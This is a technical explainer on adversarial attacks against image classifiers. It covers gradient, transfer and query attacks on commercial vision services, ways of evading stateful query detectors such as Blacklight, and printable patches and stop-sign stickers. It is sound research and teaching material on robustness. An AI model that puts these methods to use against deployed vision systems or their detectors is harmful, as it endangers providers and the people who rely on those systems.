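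To keep pixels valid, the attack optimises a new variable w in place of δ (this w has nothing to do with the weights):

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel value lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. Clipping the pixels after each step would disturb optimisers that use momentum, such as Adam, which Carlini and Wagner used. At the end they rounded each pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255. Their changes were often so small that rounding could undo them, in which case a further search changed one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again.

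The linear classifier shows why the attacker has to search for c. With κ = 0, the best δ lowers the score by 0.1536c until the score reaches zero. If c is below about 3.26, the attack stops short of the boundary and fails, and above that value it stops exactly on the boundary, 0.90 from the original input. In a real network, a larger c also makes the first steps greedy and the final change longer, so Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works. When they compared objectives, they used binary search to try 20 values of c, with 10,000 optimiser steps for each, or 200,000 steps per attack. They usually needed fewer steps, as Adam mostly came within 5% of the best result in 1,000.

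The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest pixel change, so gradient descent can shrink that change while another grows to become the largest. The ℓ∞ attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold τ and lowers τ by a tenth after each success.

In ℓ2, the attack found much smaller changes than earlier attacks did. Its average distance to the nearest wrong class on CIFAR-10 was 0.17, against 0.85 for DeepFool, although finding the nearest class took nine targeted attacks per image. In ℓ∞ its advantage was small, and in the easiest CIFAR-10 setting the repeated sign step found slightly smaller changes (0.008 against 0.009). The attack is still in standard use, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) lists it with FGSM and PGD as the main white-box attacks.

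### The defeat of defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. It involves training a network with a softmax that divides all scores by a temperature T, often 100. A second network of the same design is trained, also at temperature T, on the probabilities the first assigns to the training images, and is then used with T = 1. In the original MNIST tests, the success rate of a sparse attack fell from 91% with training at T = 1 to 0.5% with training at T = 100. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

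The second network learns scores about T times larger to offset the division by T during training. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total score size of 482 in a distilled network and 5.8 in an ordinary one. When T is set back to 1, these large scores usually make the gradient round to zero, so the defence only masks the gradient. They had already shown this in a short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They shrank the scores before the softmax, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and reached the chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST images while altering 4.7% of the pixels.

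Their new attacks use the scores directly and succeeded on 100% of images in all three norms. For randomly chosen targets, the average changes were:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. On CIFAR-10, it increased the distance to an adversarial example by around 80% in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, which is more than their conclusion suggests, but the resulting ℓ∞ change of 0.023 is still less than six steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. On MNIST, the distillation temperature had almost no correlation with this distance (−0.05), so raising it only made the older attacks fail more often.

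They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by computing high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and testing them on the distilled one. At κ = 40, nearly all of them still worked. Dividing the scores by T should also have made FGSM work again, but it didn't, and the reason remained unexplained.

### Sparse attacks

A sparse attack minimises the ℓ0 norm. In the linear example, changing one input value can move the score by at most 0.01, so an attacker must change at least 50 of the 3,072 values to cancel a score of 0.5. The ℓ0 norm has no useful gradient, so sparse attacks need another way to choose which pixels to change.

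The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), by Papernot and colleagues, changes pixels one pair at a time. It uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every class score with respect to every pixel value. For each pair of pixels, the attack calculates α, their combined effect on the target class's score, and β, their combined effect on all the other scores. It considers only pairs with positive α and negative β, picks the one with the largest −αβ, and sets those pixels to an extreme value. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches its limit on changed pixels. Trying every pair takes about 2³⁶ operations per step for a 299-by-299 colour image, so Carlini and Wagner counted JSMA as failing on ImageNet.

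Their own ℓ0 attack works in the opposite direction. It first runs the ℓ2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then scores each pixel by multiplying its change by the slope of f at that pixel, which estimates how much the pixel contributed, and fixes the lowest-scoring pixel at its original value. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the ℓ2 attack fails. On CIFAR-10 it changed 13 pixels on average for a random target, while JSMA needed 58. On ImageNet it always succeeded, changing an average of 48 pixels (0.05% of the image) for any wrong label and 5,200 (5.8%) for the least likely label. But sparse changes are usually easier to see, because each altered pixel may change a great deal.

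### One change for many images

All these attacks start again for each new image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single vector v that changes the label of most images when added to them. Their algorithm is:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of sample images.
2. Take the next image and add v. If the label has already changed, skip this image.
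3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the image across the boundary, and add it to v.
4. Project v back into the permitted budget.
5. Go through the images repeatedly until v changes the labels of the desired share.

With 10,000 sample images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, they computed one v for each of six ImageNet networks. On 50,000 new images, v changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, 500 sample images were enough to change over 30% of the labels, even though a sample that small leaves out at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The v computed on VGG-19 also changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks. These rates count any change of label, including cases where the original label was already wrong.

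On one network, a universal change altered 85% of the labels, while a random vector of the same ℓ2 length altered only 10%. To explain the gap, the researchers collected the directions of the shortest adversarial changes for many images. Most of these directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image, so different images share many of the directions in which they are vulnerable. Random vectors from the subspace's 100 most important dimensions changed nearly 38% of the labels on new images. Training one network further on images with universal changes lowered the share of labels that such changes altered from 93.7% to 76.2%, but after a second round it rose to 80.0%.

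Adding up the smallest steps is not the most efficient way to build v, because the length of the sum also depends on the steps' directions. Two steps of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point the same way, about 1.41 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposed. *Fast-UAP* (2019) speeds up the search by taking the direction of each new step into account. An adversarial patch is universal in the same sense, but it replaces one region of the image and need not be faint.

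*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2025) describes an attack that is both sparse and reusable. It looks for the input direction that most strongly disturbs a hidden layer. Power iteration finds this direction by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's Jacobian and its transpose, and the paper's truncated version keeps only the largest entries each time. With 256 sample images, the attack changed more than half of the predicted labels on an ImageNet subset while altering 5% of the pixels.

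### RisingAttacK and control of the ranking

Recent work also includes ordered top-K attacks, which use a single change to put K chosen classes at the top of the ranking in a chosen order. For example, a photograph of a dog might return "car", "tree" and "table". *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) presents RisingAttacK, which extends DeepFool's reasoning to this problem. DeepFool finds the shortest step across one linearised boundary, while RisingAttacK looks for the shortest step that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, one for each adjacent pair in the desired ranking.

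The shortest step must be a combination of the gradients of those inequalities, so the attack can avoid the slow process of optimising every pixel value separately. It keeps the scores of the K target classes and of the highest-ranked other classes (for example 5K of them), and combines the remaining scores into one smoothed maximum. It then uses singular value decomposition to turn the gradients into a small set of perpendicular directions and optimises only the weights of those directions. It repeats this for 30 or 60 rounds. Each round minimises the distance from the original image, unless the attack has gone too long without a success. In that case it minimises the distance from the current image, a goal it can meet faster.

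One step of the published derivation doesn't hold in general. Paniagua and colleagues multiply both sides of the inequalities by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves equations but not inequalities (multiplying by −1, for instance, reverses them). The case for the method therefore rests on its measured results. They compared it with an earlier method by Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, *QuadAttack* (2023), which solves for the features in the network's last layer and then searches for an image that produces them. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images and five target lists, here with 60 rounds:

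| Network and K | Success, QuadAttacK | Success, RisingAttacK | Mean ℓ2, QuadAttacK | Mean ℓ2, RisingAttacK | Seconds per image (QuadAttacK / RisingAttacK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, K = 1 | 99.96% | 99.92% | 1.44 | 0.61 | 5.3 / 0.6 |
| ResNet-50, K = 20 | 83.4% | 83.1% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 / 6.7 |
| ResNet-50, K = 30 | 20.8% | 66.4% | 11.8 | 7.0 | 3.4 / 17.0 |
| ViT-B, K = 5 | 99.8% | 57.1% | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.4 / 4.4 |
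| ViT-B, K = 30 | 32.7% | 95.3% | 9.7 | 9.7 | 5.2 / 43.4 |

For ResNet-50 at K = 20, RisingAttacK and QuadAttacK succeed about equally often, but RisingAttacK needs roughly a third of the distance. The claim that RisingAttacK consistently beats the older QuadAttacK depends on a combined score, which multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of distances. On the vision transformer ViT-B at K = 5, this score favours RisingAttacK by 1.76 to 1 even though it fails on 43% of attempts and QuadAttacK almost never fails. The averages also cover only successful attacks, so they may leave out the harder images for the method that fails more often. Paniagua and colleagues mention medical triage and face unlocking as possible targets, but they tested only four ImageNet classifiers, with full access to the weights.

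The costs below come from different hardware and networks, so they indicate only rough scale.

| Attack | Objective | Norm | Cost | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Smallest change to a chosen label | ℓ2 | Over 50 seconds per CIFAR-10 image | First demonstration; now mainly historical |
| DeepFool | Smallest change to any other label | ℓ2, adaptable to ℓ∞ | About 1 second per image, usually under 3 steps | Quick estimates of distance to the boundary |
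| Carlini-Wagner | Smallest change to a chosen label, with chosen confidence | ℓ2, with ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions | Thousands of gradient steps, at most a few minutes | Careful tests of defences |
| JSMA | Fewest pixels to a chosen label | ℓ0 | A search over all pixel pairs at each step | Sparse attacks on small images |
| Universal perturbation | One change for most images | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | Several passes over up to 10,000 images, then one addition per new image | Reusable attacks |
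| Sparse universal attack | One change for many images, on few pixels | ℓ0 | 256 sample images | Reusable attacks on part of the image |
| RisingAttacK | Smallest change to a chosen ranking | ℓ2 | 0.6 to 17 seconds per image on ResNet-50 | White-box tests of ranked outputs |

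## Attacks on models whose weights are hidden

Hiding a model's weights only stops an attacker from computing its gradients directly. The decision boundary is unchanged, so the same adversarial examples still exist. Transfer attacks search for them using gradients from a surrogate model, which takes computing time but very few queries to the target. Query attacks use the target's outputs to learn which changes move an image closer to being misclassified.

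### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Transfer works because models trained separately for the same task often have similar gradients, and the similarity needn't be strong. Take the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and weights of magnitude 0.01, whose score an FGSM step at ε = 8/255 shifts by 0.96. Suppose the surrogate's weights have the same magnitude but match the target's in sign for only 60% of the inputs. A step computed on the surrogate then moves 60% of the pixel values the right way and 40% the wrong way, so the target's score shifts by

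(0.6 − 0.4) × 0.96 ≈ 0.19

This is a fifth of the white-box effect, but about eleven times the effect of random noise of the same size.

The most likely reason for the similarity is the training data. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described are patterns in the images, so different networks trained on similar images will probably learn some of the same ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers that found overlapping decision boundaries in different models, and work by Demontis and colleagues that attributed transfer to the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

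### What raises the transfer rate

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many transfer attacks under the same conditions. Most tests used a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of ε = 16/255 and 1,000 photographs. Repeated sign steps fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images but a vision transformer, ViT, on only 7.5%. A single FGSM step fooled the surrogate on just 49.2% but transferred better to all seven other undefended networks. The repeated steps overfit to quirks that only the surrogate has.

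Momentum reduces the overfitting. At each step the attack updates a running total of gradients,

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

and moves every pixel value in the direction of the sign of g. Here μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep, and dividing by the sum of the absolute slopes gives each new gradient the same weight. Slopes that point the same way at every step build up, while those that keep changing sign cancel out.

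Input variation randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation, so the change can't depend on exact pixel positions. An ensemble attack combines several surrogates and looks for a change that fools all of them. In the table, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like the surrogate, while ViT and Swin are transformers.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
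|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Any wrong label* | | | | |
| One step (FGSM) | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Repeated steps | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| With momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| With momentum and random resizing | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| With momentum and four convolutional surrogates | (surrogate) | (surrogate) | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
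| *A chosen label* | | | | |
| SU | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Everywhere | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% |
| L2T | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

Using four surrogates instead of one more than doubled the success rate on both transformers. OPS, which combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, nearly closed the gap between similar and dissimilar architectures. These conditions favour the attacker because the perturbation budget is twice the usual 8/255, and the surrogate and target models all sort images into the same ImageNet classes.

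Targeted transfer is harder because the same perturbation must push both models toward one particular class, not just away from the correct one. SU produced its chosen label on every image with the surrogate but almost never with ViT. L2T, which searches for the most useful combination of image transformations, had the best targeted results, although it was designed for untargeted attacks. Against an adversarially trained network, L2T and Everywhere each succeeded on only 0.2% of images.

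### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns probabilities, an attacker can compute the loss from the probability of the correct class and measure each slope directly:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where h is a small step and eᵢ changes only pixel value i. Each slope takes two queries, so one gradient for an image with 3,072 inputs takes 6,144, and a 20-step PGD attack takes 122,880. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a single gradient takes 301,056. A one-sided version reuses the score of the unchanged image and roughly halves the cost, but its slopes are less accurate. The method also fails if the service rounds its scores so coarsely that changing one pixel makes no visible difference.

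Most score-based attacks save queries by changing all the pixels at once along a random direction u. They multiply the resulting slope by u and average over many directions to get a rough gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports that Bandits, an attack that draws its directions from a smaller space, needed an average of 727 queries on a ResNet-50. The attack introduced in that paper did better without estimating a gradient.

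### Square Attack

Successful ℓ∞ changes usually move nearly every pixel value by the full ε, up or down. Square Attack therefore searches only among such changes:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour channel of each stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set all its pixels to either ε above or ε below their original values.
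3. Query the model. Keep the square if it shrinks the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the label changes, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. With 10,000 queries available, the attack halves this area after 10, 50 and 200 queries, and five more times after that.

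Square changes work well against convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters across the image. A filter responds most strongly if the change covers its whole field of view. With 36 pixels to change, a 6-by-6 square completely covers a 3-by-3 filter at 16 positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle at 14, and a 2-by-18 strip at none. In tests on ResNet-50, the average number of queries fell from 401 with scattered pixels to 153 with squares, and to 73 when all the pixels in a square also changed in the same direction within each colour channel.

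With ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) and a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception-v3 and on none for ResNet-50 or VGG-16. The median number of queries was 24 for Inception-v3, 11 for ResNet-50 and 1 for VGG-16. A median of 1 means the random stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half the images.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it also exposes gradient masking, and Croce and Hein included it in AutoAttack. On the MNIST network that PGD could hardly fool in the ℓ2 norm, PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0% at ε = 2.5, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

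### Attacks that need only the label

An attacker who sees only the model's label can't measure progress until that label changes, so label-only attacks work at the decision boundary, where small changes can flip it. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. It moves towards the original image in random steps and rejects any step that restores the correct label. This takes a great many queries. HopSkipJump needs fewer. It tries many small random changes to an image at the boundary, checks which ones the model misclassifies, and uses the results to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

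Other methods treat the distance to the boundary as something to minimise. For a direction v, define

g(v) = the smallest r for which x + r·v gets a wrong label

A binary search on r finds g(v) from labels alone. Sign-OPT then tests whether g(v + τn) is larger or smaller than g(v) for about 200 random directions n, where τ is a small step, and uses the results to adjust v to reduce g(v). RayS considers only directions that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. It starts with every value moving up, then tries reversing the direction in halves of the image, then in quarters and so on, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer.

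*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DPAttack, which improves the starting point. Without querying the model, it generates noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the photograph. On ResNet-50, the boundary lay at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078 in the direction of this noise, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise. DPAttack then reverses the sign of whole runs of neighbouring pixels that share a sign. The table gives success rates on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05 for 200 images. ADBA is a faster version of RayS.

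| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

HopSkipJump performs poorly partly because the ℓ∞ limit is hard for methods that estimate the boundary's direction in so many dimensions. DPAttack's lead is largest at 50 queries and almost disappears by 1,000, so its main advantage is early in the attack.

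### Tests on commercial image services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, sent adversarial images to Amazon Rekognition, Google Cloud Vision, Baidu and Alibaba's Aliyun. They made 36,000 images from 200 photographs for each of two tasks, using 180 combinations of surrogate, training data and attack. Transfer attacks did poorly on average, but every kind had a success rate significantly above zero. Single-step attacks again did better than iterative ones. Some patterns from laboratory studies did not hold on these services. No surrogate architecture was best throughout, and a surrogate of medium depth could do better than both shallower and deeper ones. At a fixed ℓ∞ norm, perturbations with a larger ℓ2 norm transferred better.

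Success is hard to define on these services because they return several labels from a huge vocabulary. For a photograph of a baseball, Rekognition returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. A tester who looked only at the top label would count this correct answer as an error. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) therefore counts labels with similar meanings as the same. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), which tested 60 images on Baidu's service, also reports a stricter measure, in which an attack succeeds only if the correct label drops out of the top five.

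Researchers have repeated such tests since 2025, and the services remain vulnerable. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports transfer tests, which need only one query per image, on services from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Average accuracy was 60.3% on clean images, 31.1% under the momentum attack and 22.9% under a stronger attack that averages gradients from nearby points. The attacks did not cause all of these errors, since Tencent's service got 53% of the unaltered images wrong by this measure. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports an attack that starts from a surrogate and then makes a limited number of queries. It misled Baidu's service on its top three categories for 92% of 50 images, and succeeded on many of them before using all its queries.

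*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes an attack that samples from a large pool of surrogate models. The attack outperformed an ordinary ensemble on Google's and Baidu's services and on two vision-language models. Evidence for targeted attacks is more limited. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows five images to which Google's service assigned the attacker's chosen label, including "American lobster" with 89% confidence, but five selected examples don't establish a success rate. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports that a score-based attack lowered Google's and Amazon's confidence in the correct label, sometimes to zero, which is a weaker result than making them return a wrong label.

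The lowest query counts are those of Liu and colleagues, who tested two label-only attacks on ImageNet photographs at ε = 0.05:

| Service | Success, ADBA | Mean queries, ADBA | Success, DPAttack | Mean queries, DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Imagga | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |
| Tencent | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |

The average query counts include only successful attacks. All these attacks were untargeted, and when a service has thousands of overlapping labels, changing the top label is much easier than obtaining a particular one.

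### Rate limits and hidden scores

A provider can limit how fast a customer sends queries. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) lists the limits of several face-recognition services. Azure Face, for example, allows 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. At the free rate, measuring one full gradient for a 224-by-224 image would take over ten days, and a Square Attack that used all 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours. Rate limits therefore rule out the crudest methods but barely slow the newest ones, since twenty queries take only one minute.

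Returning labels without scores rules out Square Attack and gradient estimation, but it also takes the scores away from honest customers who rely on them. On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries (median 11), while DPAttack, which uses only labels, needed 180 (median 39). The test images differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an attack needs about two to four times as many queries when the scores are hidden.

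### Detecting sequences of similar queries

Query attacks send many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary customers seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of each account's queries. A network called an encoder turns each query into a list of numbers, giving similar images similar lists. If a new query's average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the history falls below a threshold, the provider blocks the account. The paper also introduced a way round this defence called query blinding, in which the attacker disguises each query with a transformation that hardly affects the model's answer.

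*Blacklight* (2020) criticises this detector for working only on small images and for clearing its history after each detection, which helps an attacker who has several accounts. Blacklight instead rounds the pixel values, so that small changes disappear, and computes hashes, which are short fingerprints that are identical for identical data. It treats two queries that share many hashes as versions of the same image. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

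Those attacks were not designed to avoid detection. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) presents an adaptive attack, OARS, which sends test queries to find how similar two images can be before the defence rejects one, then keeps later queries just different enough to avoid rejection. Adding OARS to existing attacks raised their success rate against Blacklight and similar defences from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

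Liu and colleagues evaded the Blacklight defence just by adding Gaussian noise to each query. They attacked a transformer protected by Blacklight at its official settings, with at most 100 queries per image. Before they added noise, Blacklight detected HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA every time and DPAttack on about 77% of images. The noise cut detection to 0% and raised the success rate from about 23% to 42%, but successful attacks then took around 40 queries on average, up from between 11 and 17.

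A stricter similarity threshold would catch more of these queries, but it would also block more honest customers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which look alike even when no one is attacking. The paper, which also reports evading Blacklight with a modified boundary attack, proposes checking how often the model's two highest probabilities are nearly equal. This should happen rarely with security camera stills but happens often in attacks that follow the decision boundary. The signal is weaker against an attack that succeeds after twenty queries, and an image made entirely on a surrogate arrives as a single query with no history to compare it with.

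## How an adversarial patch is made and why it survives printing

An attacker working through a camera can't set exact pixel values, and faint changes seldom survive being printed and photographed. In a patch attack, the attacker therefore picks one region, changes it as much as they like, and looks for a pattern that keeps working as the camera moves.

### The patch equation

Let p be the pattern and let m be a mask, equal to 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 everywhere else. The model then receives

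x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the image stays as it was, and inside it the pattern replaces the image completely. The only limit on p is that its values must be valid colours, between 0 and 1.

A small-norm attack changes every value a little, while a patch changes a few values a lot. The linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and weights of magnitude 0.01 shows how the two compare. An FGSM step at ε = 8/255 shifts its score by 0.96. On a mid-grey image, a patch of 8 by 8 pixels has 192 colour values and can move each of them by 0.5, so it shifts the score by

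192 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.96

A square covering about 6% of the image thus has the same effect as a faint change to the whole image. The square's ℓ∞ norm is 0.5, about sixteen times the usual limit of 8/255, so a model that withstands every change within that limit may still fail against the square.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, also wanted one pattern that would work in any picture. They write A(p, x, l, t) for the image that results from rotating and scaling the patch p by a transformation t and pasting it into image x at location l. For a target class ŷ, they look for the p that maximises

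E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

where E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. The attacker therefore needs to know nothing about the scene in which someone will place the patch.

Brown and colleagues attribute the patch's power to the way people set up image classification. A photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, so a network has to learn which item stands out most. The optimisation produces a pattern that stands out to the network more than any real object does. However, a targeted patch that has to work on every image and at every location must be much larger than a change made for one known picture.

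### Averaging over many views

An ordinary adversarial image often stops working after a slight rotation or a change of light, because the attacker optimised it for one exact set of pixel values. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) includes these changes in the optimisation. Its method, expectation over transformation (EOT), maximises the average log-probability of the target class over a chosen range of views. One round of optimising a patch works as follows.

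1. Draw a batch of images and, for each, a random location, size, angle and brightness.
2. Paste the patch into each image in that way.
3. Run the model on every image and compute the loss.
4. Trace each loss back through the pasting to the pixels of the patch, and average the resulting gradients.
5. Move the patch one step along the average, and return any invalid colour to the permitted range.

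The next round uses new views. Averaging the slopes favours pixels that have the same effect in every view. Suppose one patch pixel has slopes of 5, −4, −3 and 1 across four views, and another has a slope of 1 in all four. In the first view alone, the first pixel looks five times as useful. But its average slope is −0.25 and the second pixel's is 1, so the attack relies mainly on the second.

Step 4 works because, after rotation, scaling and brightness changes, each pixel of the final image is a weighted sum of patch pixels plus a constant. The same holds for a pattern wrapped around a solid object. For each pose, Athalye and colleagues write the rendered picture as Mx + b, where x is the surface texture, M specifies which parts of it appear where, and b is the background. They averaged over 40 poses at a time, at least eight of them new in each round.

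One simulation with flat images used 1,000 photographs, each altered to make the network Inception-v3 return a randomly chosen target class, and tested each under 1,000 random views. On average, the network returned the target class in 96.4% of views of the altered photographs, but the correct class in only 70.0% of views of the originals. Making an altered image work across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to it.

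Simulated views can miss real effects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore also averaged over photographs of real road signs, taken at different distances and angles and in different light.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

A screen can show colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Attackers deal with this by adding a non-printability score to the loss. In the version used by Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, it is

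NPS(p) = Σ min |p_pixel − c|, over the printable colours c

where the sum runs over the pixels of the patch. A pixel adds nothing if its colour is on the printer's list, and otherwise adds its distance to the nearest colour that is.

Total variation, a second added term, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

In a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, nearly every pixel adds √2 (about 1.41). In a patch with one black half and one white half, only the pixels along the border add anything. Smooth patterns also lose less as the camera moves back. When each camera pixel covers a two-by-two block of printed squares, the checkerboard turns uniform grey, while the two halves of the other patch stay black and white.

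The attacker minimises the sum of the attack loss and the two added terms, each with its own weight. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used weights of 0.01 for printability and 2.5 for smoothness. They treated printability as a plain constraint and studied only the smoothness term. A moderate smoothness weight gave the best compromise between attack strength and how well the pattern prints.

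There is little evidence on how much each term helps. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) retrained the patch of Thys and colleagues without the printability term. In a digital test, where ink plays no part, the new patch was weaker, leaving the detector with an average precision of 44.60%, compared with 24.97% for the original. Average precision summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. With only one pair of patches, the difference could come from the missing term or from luck in the optimisation. Across many patches of their own design, Bagley and colleagues found that the smoothness term made almost no difference in digital tests.

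### Stickers that changed a classifier's answer

Brown and colleagues built their patches on five ImageNet networks. In one test they trained a single patch on all five, and in another, the black-box test, they trained on four and attacked the fifth. Each measurement used 400 random images, with the patch at a random location. A pasted photograph of a real toaster was far less effective than a patch aimed at the class "toaster". The black-box patch also worked, but it had to cover a large share of the image.

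Brown and colleagues then printed a patch and laid it on a table beside a banana. The network VGG-16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence without the patch and "toaster" with 99% confidence with it. The printed patch also fooled a phone app to some extent, but only when it filled much of the picture. They suggest that omitting a printability term may have limited the patch's effect on the app.

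Eykholt and colleagues made the first detailed outdoor measurements. They attacked two networks they had built, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, which were 91% and 95.7% accurate on their test signs. They confined the change to the sign itself, because an attacker can't control the background. To decide where the stickers should go, they first let the change cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few spots, and then put sticker shapes over the spots where the network was most sensitive. Some stickers looked like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

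For the standing tests, they photographed each sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the network returned the chosen speed limit.

| Change to a stop sign | Network | Standing tests | Drive-by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
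| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with abstract stickers a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign. The graffiti stickers failed five times, all within 10 feet of the sign, and succeeded at every greater distance tested.

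The main weakness of the experiment is that a person cropped each picture to the sign before it was given to the network. When Eykholt and colleagues instead cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The networks still misclassified the sign in some way in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. These results show that a classifier can fail outdoors, but they don't show what a complete driving system would do, because a car must also find the sign.

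### Suppressing every box around an object

Attacking an object detector requires a different loss, because a detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report their patch as a toaster and still find everything else. To hide a person, the attacker has to suppress every box that would reveal the person.

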